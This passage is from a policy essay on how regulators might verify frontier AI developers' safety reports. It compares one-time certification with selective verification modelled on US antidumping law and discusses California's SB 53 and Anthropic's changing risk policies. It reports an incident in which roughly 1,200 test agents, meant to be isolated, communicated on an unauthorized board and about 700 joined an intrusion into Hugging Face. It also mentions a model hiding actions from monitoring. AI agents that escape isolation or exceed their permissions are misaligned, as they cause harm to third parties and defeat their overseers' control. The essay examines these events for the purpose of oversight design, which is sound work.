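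If the EU applied these rules to Larkfield, the January examination would come first, but the model released in March would need its own assessment, and the notified body would have to consider June's revised framework before Larkfield adopted it. September's modified model might need another assessment. The notified body would also visit periodically to check whether Larkfield still ran its tests as agreed, but it would not be required to read the quarterly summaries.

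Even the strongest version of the case for initial certification involves a good deal of later checking. The EU mostly avoids verifying individual documents by repeatedly verifying the procedures that produce them. In Vietnam, high-risk systems must undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes, according to the law firm Cooley.

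### The audits that California and New York dropped

California and New York arrived at self-reporting without any initial certification, after legislators in both states had proposed annual audits.

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits in California, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the whole bill in 2024. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) quotes part of his veto message, in which he agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols but rejected an approach "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The quoted part does not mention audits, so the veto is weak evidence that he opposed them.

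Newsom then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an ethos of "trust but verify". In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee voted 9 to 0 to add annual audits to Wiener's next bill, SB 53, despite renewed objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). An analysis by the committee presents the audits as a way to carry out the experts' recommendations on third-party assessment.

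From 2030, a large developer would have hired an auditor each year to report whether it had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days. The committee chose 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. It therefore treated the shortage of experts as a reason to delay recurring audits, not to do without them.

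The clause lasted about six weeks. The Appropriations Committee passed an amended version of the bill on August 29, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the following week Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the audit requirement had been removed. The reason is unclear. A September floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists the deletion but does not explain it. At a hearing on September 11, Wiener and Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, attributed the late amendments to talks with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Nobody mentioned the audits, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Industry pressure may well have contributed, but the hearing does not establish that.

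One might expect legislators who remove audits to strengthen whatever remains. The September analysis lists several amendments that did the opposite:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- False statements became exempt if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protections that employees kept.
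- Some kinds of safety incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.
- Developers no longer had to publish their risk assessments of internally used models, and would send the state confidential summaries instead.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. As introduced, it would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors to verify compliance, with annual reports to the Attorney General. The final law has no such requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators also removed the bill's whistleblower protections, so employees in New York must rely on general employment law. The reasons for these changes are unclear too.

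### Penalties for false statements

Section 4(e) of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would prohibit a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in a transparency report, or knowingly conveying a false impression about anything the report must cover. The ban has the same good-faith exception as the state laws. Unlike the state penalties, the federal ones would also apply to smaller frontier developers.

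The word "knowingly" in section 4(e) excludes many of the errors that a verifier might find. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield accidentally tests an older, weaker version of the March model, and Larkfield then states in its transparency report that the March model is below the danger threshold. The statement is false, but Larkfield has not broken section 4(e), because nobody there knows it is false. Or suppose the report's author has never heard of a failed test that another team ran. The government would have to argue that the other team's knowledge counts as the company's.

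Section 4(e) clearly forbids deliberate lies, but someone still has to discover them. It also allows a developer to run an easy test and report the result truthfully.

California's ban covers more carelessness than section 4(e) because it does not require a developer to know that its statement is inaccurate. A developer that sincerely makes an unreasonable claim can violate California's ban but not section 4(e). The good-faith exception in section 4(e) seems to add very little, since a company can hardly make a statement in good faith while knowing that it is inaccurate.

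It is sensible to excuse honest mistakes, because developers that faced a fine for every error would publish as little detail as they could. But a wrong test result leaves the public no safer when the mistake is honest. A verifier can correct the result without proving that anyone is to blame, which is an advantage over any penalty. The FRONTIER Act combines section 4(e) with annual audits, so its sponsors were not relying on penalties alone. A law that verified only the initial certification would rely on penalties much more.

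False reports can also matter after an accident. Transformer suggests that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which discusses the earlier draft of the federal bill, predicts that regulators will begin with the company's own documentation if harm occurs. If that documentation is inaccurate, investigators will start with a wrong account of what happened, probably after the people who could correct it have begun talking to lawyers.

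### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal problems that arise after a company is certified in January. Someone on Larkfield's cyberattack team would know about the fifth test that the company left out of its second-quarter summary. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the September hearing that bad actors will not identify themselves, but that some people inside these companies want to keep the public safe and will come forward if the law protects them.

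SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group argued that existing whistleblower law was enough, but that law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. The governor's experts had pointed out that a company can do something risky that violates its own policies without breaking any law.

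The protection has gaps. SB 53 would not protect an outside contractor who ran the fifth test. An employee can report a mistake only if they know what is in the summary, and the people who ran the tests may never see it because Larkfield sends its summaries to the state in confidence. The protection also doesn't help if nobody has noticed the mistake.

Even employees who do know of a problem may hesitate to report it. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an employee deciding whether to report a problem will probably remember the dismissals.

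### Who verifies under "trust but verify"

If penalties and whistleblowers miss a false report, the regulator has to find it. The Carnegie Endowment's report by Ziosi, Singer and others gives the fullest defense of California's approach. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. In response, SB 53 requires developers to produce evidence for future policy but lets them design their own safeguards, because they have most of the expertise.

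This is a good argument for letting companies choose their methods while the science is unsettled, but it gives little support to verifying only once. In Carnegie's account, the government continues to verify alongside the disclosures. The report was written by people well placed to know how the system works, though some have since moved to organizations with a stake in it. Cuéllar, who also co-led the governor's expert group, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' summaries.

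But California has not planned for much government testing. The September 2025 floor analysis estimated that the Office of Emergency Services would spend perhaps a few million dollars a year receiving summaries, reviewing incident reports and doing related work. If the Department of Justice hired staff to enforce the law, the analysis estimated a minimum cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would pay for very few lawyers. None of the listed tasks involves testing a model or inspecting a developer's records.

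Newsom has since moved toward outside verification. In September 2026, he ordered a new group of experts to consider whether frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments should be verified to standards that an IVO deems adequate, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, would require independent safety testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would still have to enact them, and verifying a model at every stage does not necessarily mean verifying every report about it.

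## The case for selective verification and its model in antidumping law

Under selective verification, a verifier would check only some of Larkfield's reports, but Larkfield would file every report knowing it might be checked. The regulator could select a report on request, at random, when too much time had passed since the last check, or in response to a warning sign such as an incident.

Scarce experts would then go where they are most likely to find problems. A verifier probably needs to spend little time on Larkfield's next quarterly summary if the company's models and procedures have barely changed since the last visit, but should examine it closely if a model has just been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software. Larkfield would also expose its secrets less often than if verifiers checked every cycle, but it could never assume that nobody would look again, as it could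 after a single certification.

Selective verification can miss a false report, such as the summary that omits Larkfield's fifth test, because the report may give no warning sign. A good selective rule therefore requires some checks even when nobody suspects a problem. American antidumping law has had such a rule since the 1980s.

### What exporters report, and why they report every year

A company dumps a product when it sells the product abroad for less than its normal value at home. The International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that handles these cases, explains that a finding of dumping depends on comparing those two prices. Suppose a German company sells a bearing for $12 in Germany and $10 in the United States. The $2 difference is the dumping margin. If such sales injure American manufacturers, the government charges an extra duty to offset the margin.

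The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit described how an antidumping case unfolds in *Micron Technology, Inc. v. the United States* (1997). In April 1992, the American chipmaker Micron filed a petition about memory chips from South Korea. The International Trade Commission, a separate agency from the Commerce Department, considered whether the imports were hurting American industry. The Commerce Department considered whether the Korean companies were dumping, and sent long questionnaires about their finances to Hyundai and LG's chip business.

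In this case Commerce worked out the chips' value from what they cost to make:

Dumping margin = (cost of production + profit) − U.S. price

If a chip costs $9 to make and sells in America for $9.50, and Commerce adds $1 to the cost for profit, the dumping margin is 50 cents. The exporter can eliminate that margin by understating its costs by 50 cents. It has a strong reason to do so, and the evidence is in its own books.

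The investigation only estimates the duty rate, and importers pay deposits at that rate. On each anniversary of the antidumping order, an interested party can ask Commerce to review the actual sales. The review sets the final duty for the period and the deposit rate for future imports. If nobody asks for a review, the deposits become the final duty. The first review can change the margin substantially, as when it cut Hyundai's from 11.16 percent to 0.06 percent and LG's from 4.97 percent to zero.

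So exporters, like frontier developers, may file a new report about themselves every year. Anyone who submits facts on an exporter's behalf must also certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the facts are accurate and complete, which no one at Larkfield has to do.

### When Commerce must verify

The rule on verification, 19 U.S.C. 1677m(i), is part of the U.S. Code's *Conduct of investigations and administrative reviews*. It requires Commerce to verify "all information relied upon" in three kinds of decision:

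- The final determination in an investigation. Commerce must always verify, whether or not anyone asks.
- A decision to revoke an antidumping order. Here too Commerce must always verify, so an exporter cannot escape the duties on the strength of its own figures.
- The final results of an annual review. Commerce must verify only if an interested party asks in time and Commerce made no verification in the two immediately preceding reviews of the same order. If someone shows good cause, the recent verification no longer matters.

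Only parties on the American side, such as competing manufacturers, can make the request. They have 100 days from the official notice that a review has begun, under *Verification of information* (19 C.F.R. 351.307).

The statute sets a minimum. As worded, it requires verification for good cause only if a party requests it, but the regulation requires Commerce to verify whenever it decides that good cause exists, even without a request.

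### The first two reviews

The wording is unclear about the early years. When Commerce conducts its first review, there are no preceding reviews, so a lawyer could argue that Commerce made no verification in the two preceding reviews and that a request is enough.

The courts have read the rule the other way. In *Torrington Co. v. United States* (1993), which concerned the first review of British bearings, the U.S. Court of International Trade noted that Commerce had to verify only if an interested party asked in time and showed good cause. Two years later, the Federal Circuit took the same view of the first reviews of German and Italian bearings.

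Neither court had to decide about a second review, but the same reasoning should apply because only one review precedes it. A request alone therefore does not oblige Commerce to verify until the third review. In effect, the visit during the original investigation has to suffice for the first two reviews unless a problem arises.

### Who decides what good cause is

The leading case on good cause is the Federal Circuit's *Torrington Co. v. U.S.* (1995). Torrington, an American bearing manufacturer, asked Commerce to verify everything in the German and Italian reviews. It objected that several exporters had changed their cost accounting for antidumping reporting. Commerce scheduled visits to some of them, then cancelled, partly because the Persian Gulf War had made air travel to Europe less safe for its staff. Torrington suggested that Commerce postpone the visits or examine the records in Washington.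 Commerce refused both and said it was satisfied with the exporters' answers.

Torrington argued that good cause was an objective standard that a court could apply itself. It cited a 1984 House report with four examples of good cause: a significant issue of law or fact, changed or special circumstances, discrepancies found in earlier verifications, and a likely significant impact on the result. The court replied that these could amount to good cause but did not necessarily do so. It upheld Commerce's regulation, under which good cause exists "if the Secretary decides" that it does.

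The court reached that result under *Chevron*, which required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 but left standing the earlier decisions that relied on it. Courts might not give an agency the same deference if a new AI statute used the same vague phrase.

The British case shows what a party has to do to persuade Commerce to verify. Verifiers had found discrepancies at the manufacturer SKF during the original investigation, and Torrington complained of gaps and inconsistencies in SKF's new cost figures. Commerce asked SKF for more information, received it and decided that no visit was necessary. The government argued that Torrington should have shown how much the alleged errors would change the margin. The Court of International Trade thought this went too far and required only a reasonable argument that the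 effect would be significant. Even a change of 0.01 percent could be significant if it determined whether SKF owed duties at all. But Commerce could still refuse to verify, as long as substantial evidence supported its decision.

Torrington also had to make its request by October 9, 1990, before SKF filed its cost figures on October 18. That timing is tolerable when a request needs no reasons, but a requester cannot identify errors in a report that has not yet been filed.

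The good-cause standard is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Cooper (Kunshan) Tire Co. v. United States* (2021), the Court of International Trade later cited *Torrington* to support the idea that limited resources can legitimately constrain verification. If an AI law copied this standard, an office with few staff could lawfully decline to investigate one warning after another. A request made after two unverified reviews is a stronger safeguard because it leaves Commerce much less choice.

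### A test of samples

Commerce's verifiers ask for access to all the files, records and staff they consider relevant. They may also visit the exporter's affiliates and unrelated customers. If there are too many exporters to visit, the regulation lets Commerce select a sample. Commerce must report its methods and results before its final decision.

The visits are short. Commerce spent six days each at Hyundai and LG, reviewing how the companies had calculated their figures, testing the arithmetic and tracing selected figures to company records. Micron thought this inadequate and wanted Commerce to trace each selected figure in an unbroken chain to the company's financial statements.

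The Federal Circuit disagreed. It considered a spot check reasonable and a full audit of a foreign company unrealistic, especially given Commerce's statutory deadlines. Tracing a figure to the financial statements helped show that the verification was sound, but it was not essential. Micron also had no right to a record complete enough to repeat the verification itself. In practice, then, Commerce can meet the requirement to verify "all information relied upon" by testing some of the information and relying on the rest.

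The courts still apply this approach. *Bonney Forge Corp. v. United States*, decided by the U.S. Court of International Trade in 2025, involved Shakti, an Indian maker of steel fittings. Shakti had told Commerce that it finished exported fittings on expensive computer-controlled machines and fittings for Indian traders on ordinary lathes. But its cost sheets included time on the expensive machines for some of the traders' fittings. Its American competitors suspected Shakti was shifting costs between products to lower its dumping margin.

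Commerce cancelled its visit because of the pandemic and went to the factory only after the court had sent the case back twice. In November 2023, its staff saw that the two kinds of machine stood next to each other, which supported Shakti's explanation that workers used whichever was free. They then checked the records for Shakti's two highest-volume products and found no errors. The competitors were most worried about products sold only to Indian traders. Neither of the two was such a product, but the court held that Commerce did not have to keep searching.

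A few days on site can settle a question that months of correspondence did not, which is encouraging for AI verification. But sampling works best for errors that recur throughout the records. A verifier who samples two of Larkfield's four reported tests learns nothing about the fifth test, which Larkfield did not report.

### What happens when Commerce cannot verify a figure

Commerce has to set a duty even if it cannot trust the exporter's figures. Under 19 U.S.C. 1677e, it must replace information it cannot verify with "facts otherwise available". If the exporter also failed to cooperate to the best of its ability, Commerce may draw an adverse inference by choosing available facts that are unfavorable to the exporter, such as the margin that the American petitioners alleged.

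Exporters have some protection. When Commerce finds a response deficient, it must say what is wrong and, where practicable, give the exporter a chance to fix it. It also cannot reject necessary information over a technical defect if the exporter did its best and the information arrived on time, is reasonably complete, can be verified, and is usable without undue difficulty.

The replacement can be limited to the unreliable figures. When Commerce found Hyundai's depreciation figures unreliable, it recalculated depreciation but still used other costs that it had verified. The replacement can also be the company's own unverified figures. Commerce used these as the "facts available" after it called off its first visit to Shakti, and it set a margin of zero, so the lack of verification cost Shakti nothing.

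Other exporters have fared worse. In a review of Chinese hand tools, Commerce decided that two exporters and two factories had failed verification and relied on facts adverse to them, according to an opinion of the U.S. Court of International Trade. Eleven days later, one exporter asked to supply the records that the verifiers had been unable to see, but Commerce refused because the request was too late.

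Parties often dispute whether a company kept poor records or cooperated poorly. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Antidumping* notice on Chinese paintbrushes, HACO, a party to the case, argued that Commerce should not draw adverse inferences against a company that has been "otherwise cooperative", even if it might have done more to provide some of the information.

### Verification abroad

International law permits these visits but does not require them. Article 6.6 of the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement obliges investigating authorities to satisfy themselves that the information behind their findings is accurate, except in certain circumstances. Article 6.7 lets them visit a company in another member country if the company agrees, the authorities notify its government and the government does not object.

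Under the American regulation, either the company or its government can refuse verification. Commerce may then disregard everything the company submitted and use the facts available, so a company that refuses risks losing control of the numbers. An American state could treat a foreign AI developer in much the same way, without claiming the power to send people into its offices.

### Where the comparison breaks down

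The most obvious difference is that Commerce verifies the reports itself. The exporter neither chooses nor pays the verifiers, and the agency that visits the factory also sets the duty. The regulation allows people from outside government on a verification team, but the law gives no evidence that private verifiers would do the job well, so it is a model for deciding when to verify but not who should do it.

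Antidumping verification also relies on competitors. The companies that can request it usually want higher duties on the exporter's goods, and their lawyers can see much of the exporter's confidential information. Larkfield's quarterly summaries, by contrast, go only to state offices, and few outsiders would gain much from proving one wrong.

Prices are also easier to trace than safety claims. An invoice should match a ledger, and the ledger should match financial statements that another auditor may already have examined. Even so, Hyundai calculated unit costs twice a year and Commerce wanted monthly figures, so the verifiers had to work partly from special worksheets. Verifiers can use Larkfield's logs to confirm a test's score, but they can't tell from the logs whether the test was any good.

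The last difference is how much harm a mistake can do. If Commerce accepts a false figure, the government loses revenue and American companies lose sales. Leaving two annual reviews unverified is a reasonable risk when that is the worst outcome. Doing the same with AI developers' reports is riskier, because a false figure could hide a model that could help carry out a mass-casualty attack.

### A six-year calendar

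Suppose a state applied the antidumping rule to AI developers anyway. A verifier certifies each developer in January 2027 instead of conducting an original investigation, and each year's reports count as one review. In the table, someone requests a verification whenever a request is enough to require one. Larkfield has its serious incident in August 2027 and no further problems.

| Reports for | Developer with no warning signs | Larkfield, if the incident check restarts the count | Larkfield, if it does not |
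|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Not verified | Verified, for good cause | Verified, for good cause |
| 2028 | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified |
| 2029 | Verified on request | Not verified | Verified on request |
| 2030 | Not verified | Verified on request | Not verified |
| 2031 | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified |
| 2032 | Verified on request | Not verified | Verified on request |

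The developer with no warning signs is verified every third year, a schedule much like the three-year cycles in some emissions rules. Larkfield's result depends on how the law counts earlier verifications. The antidumping rule appears to count any verification in the two preceding reviews, including one for good cause. If an AI law copied that rule, Larkfield would face no more verification in six years than a developer with a clean record, despite having had a serious incident. Its 2029 reports would also go unchecked because someone had examined an incident report in 2027. An AI law should restart the count only after a verification that covered the whole year's reports.

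It should also count separately for each developer. The antidumping statute refers to earlier reviews "of the same order", and one order can cover many exporters. Read literally, that wording could allow a visit to one exporter to postpone a visit to another.

Someone still has to request the check in 2029. Competing developers have the expertise to spot a doubtful claim, but they might use requests to harass Larkfield, or quietly agree not to make requests about each other. Safety groups and customers could make requests about published frameworks and transparency reports, but they have never seen the summaries and so have little basis for questioning them. The state office, the Attorney General and the developer's own staff, including contractors, are better placed to make requests. Making the third-year check automatic would be simpler still, because no one in AI has as much reason to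 request one as a bearing manufacturer with a German competitor has in an antidumping case.

Antidumping law's rule on revocation is also worth copying. A developer that claims it no longer falls under the reporting law, for example because its revenue has dropped, should have to prove that to a verifier before it stops reporting.

### Good cause at an AI developer

The House report's examples apply fairly well to AI developers' reports. A critical safety incident is plainly a special circumstance, and the verifier should check both the incident report and the next quarterly summary. The state office should have no discretion to refuse this verification. After *Torrington*, legislators who want certain events to lead to verification have to list those events in the law and use the word "must".

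A whistleblower's report can raise a significant issue of fact. The employee should not have to prove the claim or say how dangerous the model is. As with SKF's costs, a reasonable argument that the error matters should be enough to justify a check. "The March model crossed the threshold in a test that isn't in the summary" would qualify, but "Management doesn't care about safety" probably would not, because it gives a verifier nothing to look up. The office would need to accept these reports throughout the year, since Larkfield's staff cannot spot an omission in July's summary by an April deadline.

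A change to a developer's framework should trigger verification when it loosens the framework. If Larkfield raised its danger threshold in June, a verifier should find out whether a model had recently come close to the old one. If Larkfield only corrected some names and added a test, no visit is needed. This trigger also belongs on the mandatory list, because the exporters in *Torrington* had allegedly changed how they calculated the numbers they reported, and Commerce still did not visit them.

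Discrepancies found in an earlier verification should count as a reason to verify again for at least the next year. A result very close to a danger threshold should also count, for the same reason that 0.01 percent can matter to an exporter. A small error in Larkfield's score is harmless when the model is far below the threshold, but it could change which safeguards apply when the model is just below.

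New models are the hardest case because developers release them so often. If every new model counted as good cause, Larkfield would face verification every year, which would hardly be selective. If none did, Larkfield could release a far more capable model in 2027 that would go unexamined until 2029.

### The EU's rule for new models

The EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply with the AI Act's separate rules for frontier models. The code is voluntary, according to a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter, published on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Developers can show compliance in other ways, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code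 of Practice* (2025).

Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test their models in addition to the developers' own tests, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The code defines these evaluators as independent of the developer in finances, operations and management, and free to reach their own conclusions. They also get considerable access, which can include a model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safety measures.

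According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer needs outside evaluators unless it has already shown that the model is comparable in safety to an earlier one, or it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The comparison is with a "safe reference model", whose design, capabilities and safeguards the developer must know well enough to compare. The reference model must also have either gone through the developer's full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company about to release Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can demonstrate that Opus, the most capable, is safe and protects Sonnet in a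 similar way, it can rely on much of the same work for Sonnet.

This is a sensible way to save experts' time, but both exceptions are generous. An older reference model may never have had an outside evaluation, so a chain of "comparably safe" models could start from one that only its developer had tested. The exception for a shortage of evaluators is also most likely to apply when many companies are releasing models at once, which is when outside testing might matter most.

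The EU's evaluators also do a different job from Commerce's verifiers. They test the model, and would have no particular reason to search Larkfield's files for a missing test.

An American state could combine the two approaches. A new model would count as good cause for verification unless Larkfield showed that it was no more dangerous than a model whose reports a verifier had already checked. Without that showing, the verifier would check the new model's transparency report and the next quarterly summary. This rule would exempt most minor updates but not a large jump in capability.

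### What an unverifiable report would cost

An AI regulator has no duty rate to recalculate, so its best option for applying the facts available is to use the developer's own danger threshold. Suppose Larkfield reports that a model stayed below the threshold for cyberattacks, but the verifier cannot confirm it. The regulator could treat the claim as unproven and ask for other evidence, such as a new test by an outside evaluator. If Larkfield had deleted the logs or refused to produce them, the regulator could presume that the model had crossed the threshold. Larkfield would then have to apply the safeguards its framework requires above the threshold until it proved that the model had stayed below it.

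Unlike a penalty for false statements, this would not even require the government to prove that the report was wrong. Larkfield would have to keep records that supported its report. Restrictions on its newest model would also come sooner than a fine, and for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, they would probably hurt more than a $1 million penalty.

An honest developer could suffer if the regulator applied the adverse presumption too quickly, because logs get lost and test methods change between quarters. The antidumping safeguards would help by requiring the regulator to tell Larkfield what was missing, give it a fixed time to respond, and reserve the adverse presumption for a developer that had not done its best. But the rule should not let the regulator rely on the developer's unverified claim instead, as Commerce did with Shakti.

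California and New York would have to give their state offices this power and set minimum safeguards for models above a threshold. Without those minimums, a developer whose framework prescribed almost nothing could lose its records and be no worse off.

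## How long an initial certification stays accurate

Suppose Larkfield's verifier finds in January that staff cannot delete an inconvenient test result. If nobody changes that rule, the finding will still be true in December. The verifier also finds that the company's newest model is well below the danger threshold for cyberattacks, but this is weak evidence about the next model Larkfield trains. Certifying a developer only once is therefore easiest to justify for things that change slowly. Leading developers publish enough about themselves to show roughly which those are.

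### How often the models change

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, published scores for Claude Opus 5 on July 24. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, according to 9to5Mac, and Opus 5.5 on September 22, according to Reuters. That is about one launch every five weeks, not counting Sonnet 5.5, which also came out in September.

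A new model is more likely to make a certification outdated if it is more dangerous than the last one. OpenAI first treated a launch as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. On September 1 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the next level up. A verifier who certified OpenAI's cyber safeguards in January would have done so before the company had released a model at either level.

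A certificate can also become too pessimistic. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Its testing methods have changed too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, which the company completed in October, almost three months early. A verifier who had studied the company's methods the preceding January would not have known about this system.

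### How often the frameworks change

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The company issued the second version in October 2024, 13 months after the first. In 2026, it issued five versions in less than five months, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
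| 3.0 | February 24 | Rewrote the whole policy, introduced regular Risk Reports and made promises to delay AI development depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
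| 3.4 | July 8 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again and let the company restrict its unredacted Risk Reports to a smaller group of staff |

The February change was the most important. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development. A certificate issued in January that recorded the old promise would have become inaccurate within two months.

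Three of the four later revisions changed how Anthropic defines a danger threshold. A verifier who had certified that the company tested its models against the right threshold would have had to check again after each of those three revisions.

These figures should be read with caution. They come from one company, and its changelog doesn't show how often its legally required framework changed, because it handles its duties under laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Some parts of the policy have also lasted. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy, before October 2024 and still had one in July 2026. A verifier could reasonably certify an arrangement like this for a year or more.

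### What Anthropic's Risk Reports and their reviewers found

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood on a date up to 30 days earlier. It publishes a separate analysis between reports if it decides that a newly released model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, or that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

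Frequent checks can come at the expense of thorough ones. In 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum time between comprehensive assessments from three months to six for models it kept improving after their initial training, because staff were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. That experience is a reason for caution about requiring a full examination every quarter.

In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and would also be very low for future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This is close to an initial certification for a whole family of models. But 15 weeks after METR's review, Anthropic published a new sabotage report for Opus 4.6, because it had promised one for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.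 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

METR had to review the Opus 4.6 report twice. It received one version dated February 11 and another on March 3, and METR (2026) promised a further review if changes to the public version affected its opinions. In its second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

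In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism does not mean that the risk was high, but outside review is meant to find weaknesses of this sort.

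Even a recurring check can arrive after its subject has changed. METR (2026) published the review on May 8, five weeks after Anthropic redefined the threshold for automated research. On the same day, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable Anthropic model, to its chart of how long a task AI can complete.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has five subsections on changes to the policy since the last report. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and behavior might change suddenly as models grow. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of this report. Without such a request, the policy requires an outside review only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would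 need to judge the risk.

### What a January certificate would have covered at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

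METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

If a verifier had certified OpenAI in January, the certificate could have covered whether the company had rules for isolating agents during tests and kept logs of what they did, and who could stop a test. These facts might well have been the same in July. But the certificate could not have covered how engineers set up that particular test, or what 1,200 of the July agents would do together.

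The hardest fact to classify is whether the isolation was good enough. A verifier could have tried to break out of it in January with the models available then, failed, and honestly certified it. Six months later, the same isolation might not hold against more capable agents, even if nobody had changed it. A rule that requires a new check only when the developer changes its safeguards would not require one in this case.

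A recurring check might have missed the intrusion too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from February 16 to March 16. This outside assessment was unusually relevant, but it ended almost four months before the attack. The intrusion is good evidence against a certificate that lasts for years, but much weaker evidence for any particular audit schedule, because only someone watching while the test ran could have stopped it. An audit afterwards could at least have checked OpenAI's account of what happened.

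### How European cars passed the test

European car regulators relied heavily on an initial check. Before a manufacturer sells a new type of car in the EU, a national authority must approve it, based partly on laboratory tests of a representative vehicle. These tests also produce the official fuel consumption figure. The manufacturer must keep building cars that match the approved type, but for many years regulators did not routinely compare the official figure with drivers' actual fuel use.

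Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee (2021) made that comparison in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* They used fuel-card records from roughly a quarter of a million Dutch drivers, which showed how much fuel each driver bought and how far they drove. From these records they calculated each car's fuel use on the road and compared it with the official figure. The gap grew sharply after European governments began tying emission limits and taxes to the official figures.

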